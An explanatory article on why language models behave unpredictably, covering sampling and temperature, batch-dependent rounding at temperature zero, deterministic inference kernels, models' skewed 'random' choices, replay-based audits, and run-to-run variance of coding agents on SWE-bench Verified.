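# Why AI models behave unpredictably: sampling, unknown internals and emergence, and what each means for oversight

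## Three explanations of unpredictable behaviour

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Neither its developers nor its users can reliably predict how it will answer a question. Researchers give three explanations. First, a model draws each piece of its answer at random, so the same question can bring different answers. Second, nobody fully understands how the billions of numbers inside a model produce those answers. Third, large models sometimes have abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of.

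Oversight is what developers, evaluators and regulators do to detect, limit or prevent harmful model behaviour before and after release. The methods that work depend on which explanation applies. When output is random, an evaluator can repeat a test many times, but repetition will not show her what a model that nobody has trained yet will be able to do.

### From text to a sampled answer

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one attempt to the next, go through the mechanism in detail. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model turns these tokens into lists of numbers, combines information from earlier positions with later ones, and ends with a single list, the vector h, for the last position. Every token in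 the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, wᵢ, which training has settled. The score of token i as the next piece of text is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a constant learned for that token. A token scores high when its vector lines up with h. Since h depends on the text so far and wᵢ does not, the same token can score high after one question and low after another.

Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

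pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing the same model scores by T doubles them to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1.00, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding pushes the total slightly above 1). At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually take the most probable token every time instead.

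At any higher temperature the program samples, meaning it picks the next token at random according to the probabilities. One way to do this is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, the first token occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.67, the second from 0.67 to 0.91, and the third the rest. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so if the number is 0.80, it picks the second token.

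A deterministic algorithm produces these random-looking numbers from a starting number, the sampling seed, and the same seed always yields the same series of draws. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and gives both the same seed and opening text. If the software versions match and the code runs on an ordinary processor, the two copies should write identical text, even though both are sampling.

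Once the program has picked a token, it adds the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation. One early draw can therefore alter every probability after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token continuation can take up to 50,000²⁰ forms, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³.

In a chatbot, a divergence may change only the wording. It matters more in an agent, a system that uses a model's output to call tools and take actions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. In one run (one complete attempt at the task), the sampled text causes the software to look up the order. In another, a few different tokens cause it to escalate the case to a human. Run-to-run variation, meaning differences between runs of the same model on the same task under the same settings, can also have causes other than sampling. Databases and web pages change between runs,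 and a provider's servers process requests in groups whose makeup varies, which can slightly change the scores even at temperature zero.

### Training and the numbers inside

The vectors wᵢ are a small part of a model's weights, the numbers that the calculation applies to every text. Before training, the weights are random. Developers then run an algorithm that gradually adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token of its training text. Developers don't enter facts or rules of grammar by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergent abilities that programmers specify how the network learns and find out afterwards what it has learned.

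The weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. The activations change from one question to the next. They are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the weights and the text it is processing, and h is one set of activations. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

Training also uses a random seed, which fixes the model's starting weights and often the order of its training data. A new training seed therefore produces a different model, whereas a new sampling seed produces another answer from the same model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models repeatedly, changing the starting weights and data order together. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also compares training runs that differ in only one of the two.

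### Sampling, unknown internals and emergence

Sampling explains only why a model gave one answer rather than another it could also have given. It does not explain why one answer had a probability of 0.67 and another 0.09, and it does little to explain why a model ever produces a certain kind of answer.

The probabilities come from the model's internals. Anyone who has the weights can compute the probabilities for a given text by running the model, but people mostly cannot predict its response just by inspecting the weights. CSET contrasts models with cars, which engineers can largely explain part by part because people designed the parts. A trained model's weights still look like billions or trillions of random numbers. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside, but the results have not been simple. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites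 work at the AI company Anthropic which concluded that a faithful account of a model's mechanisms apparently takes an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even where the context is fairly simple. This source of unpredictability remains at temperature zero, because an output can be the same every time and still be one that nobody predicted before first running the model.

Emergence is the most confusing of the three explanations because the word has two uses, which CSET separates. In the study of complex systems, behaviour is emergent when it is hard to work out from the parts alone. Ant colonies and market prices are the usual examples. By this standard, every ability of a neural network is emergent, since developers design only the network's basic structure and the training algorithm. Used this way, the word adds little to the explanation from unknown internals, which also rests on the difficulty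 of working out a network's behaviour from its parts.

In the more recent use, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones did not predict it. Krakauer and colleagues give a much-cited example from tests of three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The definition that made the term popular, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), required only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. As CSET points out, it left out suddenness and unpredictability, though the paper's argument relied on both. Other researchers have since disputed how sudden the jumps are. Only this second use of the term offers an explanation separate from sampling and unknown internals, because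 it concerns what can be inferred about one model from another.

Krakauer and colleagues think that most of this literature misuses the word "emergence". They say a system shows emergence when a few summary quantities can replace many details and still predict what happens, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense requires no sudden change, and it makes a system easier to predict, which is nearly the reverse of what the term suggests in discussions of AI. A jump in a test score is not evidence of it unless researchers also find compact representations of this kind inside the network. Their definition is probably the better scientific concept, but the usage in scaling research is now established, and it describes a real problem for anyone trying to anticipate what the next model will do.

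Philosophers also distinguish weakly emergent behaviour, which follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulating them, from strongly emergent behaviour, which does not follow from the parts even in principle. A language model's output follows by arithmetic from its weights, its input and the random draws, and running the model is the simulation. In a footnote, CSET therefore rules out strong emergence for deep learning. Some of the unpredictability might still be fundamental for other reasons, but that is a separate argument.

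### Unpredictable to whom, and about what

Whether a model is unpredictable depends on who is predicting, what they know, and what they are trying to predict. They may want to predict a single answer, a rate over many answers, or the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. In the example with three tokens, someone without the sampling seed cannot tell which token will come next at temperature 1. But if they can see the scores, they can calculate each token's rate exactly, and the first token will come up about 67 times in 100.

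*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the subject as a research field, has a formula for this dependence on the predictor. In its simpler version, unpredictability is

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

where the minimum runs over every predictor p̂ that someone could build within a given budget of computing power, memory and data. V is the outcome of interest, such as whether an answer is correct or safe; i, s and u stand for the task, the system and the user; v is what actually happened; and S is a penalty for forecasts that miss. So Q is the average penalty that the best affordable predictor still pays. A bigger budget can lower it without any change to the AI system.

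However, chance sets a minimum forecast error. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads on every toss. The average squared error is then 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and more computing power cannot reduce it. A system that always fails can be predicted without error (Q = 0), which is one reason not to treat predictability as good in itself.

Systems with the same average performance can also differ greatly in how well people can predict where they will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. For one of them, a simple formula based only on how winding the road is predicts quite well where it will do badly. For two others, even a simple combination of windingness and fog predicts little. A passenger would reasonably prefer the first car, even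 though its average is no better.

Users can misjudge how well they can predict a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people use a program that classified the sentiment of texts, and varied how random its output was. More randomness made people worse at predicting the program's behaviour but did not lower their ratings of its predictability. Explanations of the output changed the ratings without improving the predictions. The program was a simple classifier, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots.

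Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word. The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it will both give heads a probability of one half, but only the second person would learn much about the coin from a hundred tosses. An evaluator who has seen a model answer a question only once is in a similar position to the second person, because she knows neither which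 answer will come next nor how often the model gives each answer.

The boundary between chance and missing knowledge depends on the situation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two groups of data points that overlap when a predictor sees only one measurement of each point, so part of the uncertainty looks like chance. A second measurement separates the groups, and the apparent chance disappears. Similarly, the random draw behind a model's answer is chance to a user, but an engineer who has the weights, the sampling seed and the exact software setup could compute it.

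To understand a particular result, it is more useful to ask what the researchers held fixed, what they varied and what information would have let someone predict the outcome than to label it "random" or "emergent". If answers to the same question from the same weights differ, but stop differing once the sampling seed is also fixed, then sampling caused the differences and the seed was the missing information. If researchers alter the training data and the finished model behaves in ways that nobody foresaw, the sampling seed doesn't explain the surprise; the researchers lacked an understanding of how the data would change the model's internals. If researchers vary model size, the relevant information is how smaller models performed, and the test is whether a scaling law (a curve fitted to the loss or scores of models of different size, data or training compute) would have predicted the larger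 model's results.

Experiments cannot always separate the effects of sampling from other causes. If an agent works on a live website on Monday and again on Tuesday, both the page and the random draws used in sampling may differ, and the two results alone cannot show which difference mattered.

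## One prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero

A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where the absence of random draws should make every answer identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

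All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first split after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this split did not change the facts. The 8 "New York City" texts can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 came from later splits among the other 992.

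One prompt and one model can't show how often such differences matter, but a test by Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gives some idea. In *Detent*, they changed only the load on a server running SGLang, an open-source program for serving models to many users, and got different answers on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems (2.5%).

### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store a model's numbers with limited digits and round the results of calculations, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them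 in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

A model's calculation consists largely of long sums. The score wᵢ · h, for instance, may add up thousands of products, one for each position in the two vectors. A kernel, a small program that carries out one such operation on a graphics processor (GPU), divides the work among the processor's many cores. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch because this is much more efficient. A large batch contains enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can add up whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split a single sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result.

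The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Their number affects only the rounding, and their text does not leak into the answer.

Usually this makes no difference, because the most probable token leads by a wide margin, but it matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" came to 46.65% and "know" to 46.64%, so the program picked "have". The lead in the first run corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. In the 16-bit number format used for these runs, numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores lay in that range, a single rounding step was enough to erase the lead.

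A single flipped token can then change the rest of the text, just as an early random draw can. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chatbot requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. In most of the cases they plot, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, most outputs differed again almost immediately.

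### Why thread timing is not the cause

The kernels that generate a language model's text almost always combine the cores' partial totals in a fixed order, so tiny random differences in the cores' speed don't change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. The company disputes a common explanation that blames the timing of the cores, and quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues. In that explanation, the cores work in parallel and each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Programs can work this way, and timing can matter in training, where one widely used kernel adds results in order of arrival.

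So if a server received the same requests in the same batches, it would give the same answers again. The server's operator could in principle record those batches, just as it could record the sampling seed, even though the variation looks like chance to a user. Servers that use ordinary processors instead of GPUs can have the same problem, because their order of addition can also change with batch size.

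Making the order of addition independent of the batch should remove this variation, and Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels to do it. For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the work in the same way for every batch size. Attention, which combines information from earlier positions in the text, is harder because it is slow on long texts unless several cores share each sum. Standard kernels split each sum into a number of parts that depends on how many cores would otherwise be idle. The company instead kept the size of each part constant, so 1,000 positions always divide into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

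With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the researchers changed the arithmetic but kept the same model, prompt and temperature.

### Numerical precision in reasoning models

Rounding has larger effects on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In their NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The models included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and the tests included AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

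In BF16, a common 16-bit format, this model's accuracy on AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,190 tokens. The paper's abstract describes these figures as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. Because they are standard deviations, the gap between the highest and lowest setups must have been larger. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero.

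The 9.15-point standard deviation in accuracy is partly due to the small size of the test. Each of the 30 problems counts for 3.3 points, so the deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. In BF16, however, its responses to more than 90% of those problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Many of these differences evidently don't change the final answer, but a researcher who measures the length of a model's reasoning could still mistake the effect of a different GPU for an improvement.

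Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size completely, but only as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller and flips rarer, including flips between GPU types, but some remain. Full 32-bit calculation also roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore offer a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

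### The cost of identical answers

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up some of the optimizations that keep every core busy. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single GPU. The standard version of vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42, still 62% longer than the standard version. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a 34% average slowdown with its two faster attention kernels.

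On a shared server, one user's request for a deterministic answer can slow everyone down. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their own system generates text with the fast kernels and then recalculates it in blocks of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system returns to the last matching token and continues from there. Only requests that need determinism are checked, so the amount of extra computation depends on how many there are.

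More recent work has reduced the slowdown further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the serving program chooses a different kernel when the batch changes. By fixing these choices in advance, they got within 4% to 17% of normal speed per token, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed and leaves the kernels unchanged. In tests with batches of four requests, this added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time. Each system's developers tuned and timed it themselves on a handful of models, so an operator with different traffic might see a larger slowdown.

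Developers also have a commercial reason to want this. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts at a task and another recalculates the probability of each token to adjust the weights. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard software, the two programs agreed exactly on between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the researchers ignored the mismatch, and ran smoothly when they corrected for it statistically or made the two calculations identical.

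A deterministic mode may also not be fully deterministic. Besides changing the batch size, a server may cut a long prompt into different pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied all of these and compared the scores bit by bit. vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B, none of the four deterministic setups they tried in vLLM and SGLang passed every comparison in any category. When only the batch changed, vLLM's scores for Gemma matched in 193 of 296 comparisons with one attention kernel and 242 with another. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta version and does not list Gemma 3 among the tested models. A mismatch in the bits need not change the output text, but an auditor who relies on exact replay has to check the particular model and setup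 first.

### Whether determinism hides what a model can do

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism is the wrong goal, because a model assigns a probability to every possible answer and reducing this to one answer per prompt hides most of what the model might do. The paper reports that single deterministic runs miss abilities that show up only in some samples, make models look more robust to rewording than they are, and underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous answers. Some methods also improve a model's reasoning by sampling several solutions and taking a vote, which doesn't help if the solutions are all the same. The paper instead favors keeping the frequencies of different answers stable across seeds, hardware and batches, and keeping the answers' meaning and safety the same when a prompt is reworded.

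These are good reasons not to judge a model by one run at temperature zero, but much weaker reasons to reject batch-invariant kernels. Deterministic inference can include sampling, although Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism, the strictest kind, in a way that rules it out. In its deterministic mode, SGLang accepts a sampling seed with each request, and LMSYS says the same input and seed always give the same answer, even above temperature zero. An evaluator can therefore collect 1,000 answers, each with a different seed, estimate how often the model does something dangerous, and later replay any worrying answer.

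Rounding is also not a useful substitute for sampling, because it changes the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. In the earlier three-token example, a program at temperature zero will pick the first token whatever the batch size. An evaluator could repeat the test many times without seeing the third token, which a user at temperature 1 would get about 9 times in 100.

The precision experiments support part of the objection. Yuan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME with sampling turned on and averaged its accuracy over many runs. Across six hardware setups in BF16, the standard deviation was 1.72 points for the average of 16 runs and 0.37 for the average of 64, compared with 9.15 for single runs at temperature zero. The comparison isn't perfect, because the temperature-zero test also varied the type of GPU. Still, a deterministic mode would have made each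 of those single scores repeatable without showing the evaluator that another machine would have given a noticeably different one.

### Asking a model for a random choice

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that even with sampling turned on, models are bad at making random choices when asked to. The researchers told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D, and to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70% of the time, B about 30%, and D 0.1%.

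An attacker who has watched the agent will go for the server it inspects least. If pᵢ is the share of inspections that server i receives, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − min pᵢ

With equal shares this is 75%, the lowest value any strategy can achieve. For the three Gemini models it was between 96.6% and 99.9%.

The draw is random, but the probabilities behind it are skewed. When Qwen3-8B was asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, the probabilities read directly from the model were 66% for one digit and 31% for another. In the base version, which has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, every digit had a probability between 5% and 14%. That training therefore seems to make the skew much worse. The order of the options also affects which one models prefer. They preferred "up" when the list began with "left" and "right", but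 preferred "left" and "right" when it began with "up" and "down".

Changing the temperature did not solve the problem at any setting from 0 to 10, and very high temperatures also produced malformed answers. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, found similar failures across 448 tasks that involve chance, such as drawing from a named distribution or shuffling a list. For each task they collected 100 answers and tested statistically whether these could plausibly have come from the correct distribution. Even with a lenient threshold, no model passed more than 40% of the tasks. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%. Reasoning helped somewhat.

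This skew makes an agent easier for an attacker to predict than its operator intended. An operator who needs a random choice should have ordinary software make it. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models could turn a random number in the prompt into a draw from the requested distribution, so their weakness is in producing the randomness themselves.

### What an overseer can do with a repeatable answer

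If a deployed model gives a harmful answer, a deterministic system lets engineers reproduce it and study the activations behind it, provided the developer has kept the prompt, the settings, the sampling seed and the exact software setup. With ordinary serving, they might get different text and never see the failure. To reproduce an agent's behavior, they would also need a record of everything its tools returned.

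Replay can also show whether a company is running the model it claims to run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which a verifier uses the provider's sampling seed to calculate which token a trusted copy of the model would have picked at each position. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match, even without special kernels, and the mismatches are mostly near-ties between tokens. If the provider has secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each to save money, the mismatches become larger and more frequent, and the verifier can detect this almost without error from about 300 tokens. The method could also catch honest mistakes, such as a bug at Anthropic, mentioned in the paper, that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

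Such an audit is less sensitive when the provider and the verifier use different hardware, because the verifier must tolerate more mismatches that occur even when the provider is honest. With one model, differences between two types of GPU made it hard to detect when a provider that had promised a temperature of 1.0 was using 1.1. If both sides used the same hardware and batch-invariant kernels, the verifier could simply check whether the outputs were identical.

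Comparisons between models also become cleaner. An evaluator who tests a model before and after a safety update, using the same seeds and arithmetic, knows that any change in the answers comes from the update and not from server load. She still needs many prompts and seeds, because the update may have improved one answer and made others worse.

None of this lets anyone predict what a model will do. Before Thinking Machines Lab ran the model with its new kernels, nobody could have said what text about Feynman all 1,000 runs would produce. Finding out how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt would have required another run.

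## Coding agents run ten times on the same tasks

The Feynman test measured differences in wording. With an agent, a few different words can lead to a different command, whose output becomes part of the text the model reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this changes coding agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from public software projects. For each task, the agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and edits the code, then automated tests check the result. Most published scores on such benchmarks come from a single run of each task.

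A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. The researchers used Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model after further training on coding tasks), and Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral. They ran each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each of the six agents attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature its developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table shows the average share of tasks solved and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation of the ten scores in percentage points.

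| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

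The best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst, depending on the setup. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A researcher who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a 5-point improvement.

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of an agent with this standard deviation will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16%. Many papers claim improvements of this size from single runs.

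Temperature zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents, and the spread was larger for four. Rounding on the server and differences in what the tools return can still make runs differ. The increases may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has a margin of error of about a quarter.

Temperature zero did change the average. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. The choice of scaffold mattered even more for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks in one and 34.9% in the other. These results support the argument in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that developers should retest the affected parts whenever they change the model, prompt or tools.

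OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 audited problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

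The averages in the table are therefore poor measures of skill. But each agent faced the same tests in all ten runs, so faulty tests alone cannot explain why its scores differed. Faulty tests may have changed how much the scores varied. A test that rejects every correct solution removes some variation, because the agent fails the task in all ten runs, while one that accepts some correct solutions and rejects others adds variation.

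### How two runs come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at temperature 1 and token 32 at temperature 0. The median was within the first 1% of the text, so temperature 0 delayed the split only slightly.

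In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a program for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model guessed which file it needed, searched only that file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

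The example shows how a small difference can grow, but it doesn't show that the choice of "search" or "check" decided the outcome. To test that, someone would have to start many runs from each version and compare the success rates. Runs nearly always diverge early, yet many tasks have the same result every time. For about 73% of tasks, five runs with Devstral-2 in nano-agent either all succeeded or all failed.

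### One success in five tries, or five in five

DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4% in R2E-Gym does not show whether it solves the same third of the tasks in every run or a different third each time. Two other measures help to distinguish these cases. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose there are N tasks and m runs of each, and cᵢ of the runs of task i succeed. The estimates are

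pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs. The 10 runs form 45 pairs. Both runs fail in 15 of the pairs, so pass@2 for this task is 1 − 15/45, or 67%. Both succeed in 6 pairs, so pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%. Squaring the 40% success rate would give 16%, which is too high because it lets the same run be picked twice.

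Two hypothetical agents both score 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each try, so its pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and its pass@5 is about 97%. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but not the second, though if she can easily recognize a correct solution, five tries with the second will almost always produce one.

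DeepSWE-preview falls in between. In R2E-Gym at temperature 1, it solved 34.4% of tasks on one try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, solving 63.5% on one try, 76.2% at least once in five, and 49.1% in all five. The largest gain from retrying came at temperature zero, where Devstral-2's success rate in R2E-Gym was 24.9 percentage points higher with five tries than with one.

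In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research and practice, Jarmak (2026) recommends choosing the measure that best matches how people will use the agent. pass@k suits a coding tool that can keep trying until its work passes the tests. It also suits an evaluator testing for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can try again. pass^k is more relevant to an agent that issues refunds without supervision, where every failure affects a customer. With either measure, ten runs per task provide little information about failures that happen once in many thousands of runs.

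### How much of the outcome is chance

The variation in results has two parts, chance between runs and differences in difficulty between tasks. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent solves task i, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total variance of a single result on a randomly chosen task, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The first term on the right is the variance due to chance once the task is fixed. The second is the variance due to differences in difficulty between tasks.

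For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the total variance is 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.232. If runs on different tasks are independent, the run-to-run variance of the whole score is the chance term divided by 500. The standard deviation was 1.1 points, or 0.011, so the chance term is 500 × 0.011² = 0.061, which is 26% of the total. The other 74% comes from differences between tasks.

The assumption of independence may be wrong. If a server problem disrupted many tasks during one run, the scores would vary more, and chance would appear to play a larger part. The standard deviation is also only a rough estimate.

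The pass@5 and pass^5 figures provide a check that doesn't require tasks to be independent. Their difference, 27.1%, is the share of tasks with mixed results in five runs. For a single task, the probability of a mixed result is 5v − 5v², where v = p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The average v must therefore be between 0.054 and 0.072, so chance accounts for 23% to 31% of the total. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the same calculation gives 33% to 44%.

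This split affects the precision of a benchmark score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, since people usually want to know about the skill behind the score. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the average over that larger set. With K runs of each of n tasks, it is

SE = √[(variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K) / n]

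For Devstral-2, the standard error is about 2.2 points with one run per task and 1.9 with ten. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a single run that scores 63.5% has an interval of about 59% to 68%. Even unlimited reruns would leave a standard error of almost 1.9 points, because they would not add any tasks.

Reruns help more when chance plays a larger part. In one of Miller's examples, the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and chance makes up two-thirds of the total variance. Running each question four times instead of once then halves the variance of the score.

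A benchmark can give similar scores on every rerun and still be imprecise. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports low run-to-run variance for a benchmark of 16 coding scenarios, each played with two simulated users. Its scores average several grades that language models give to the whole session, which probably makes them steadier than a pass-or-fail result. But with so few scenarios, a different set of 16 might rank the agents differently.

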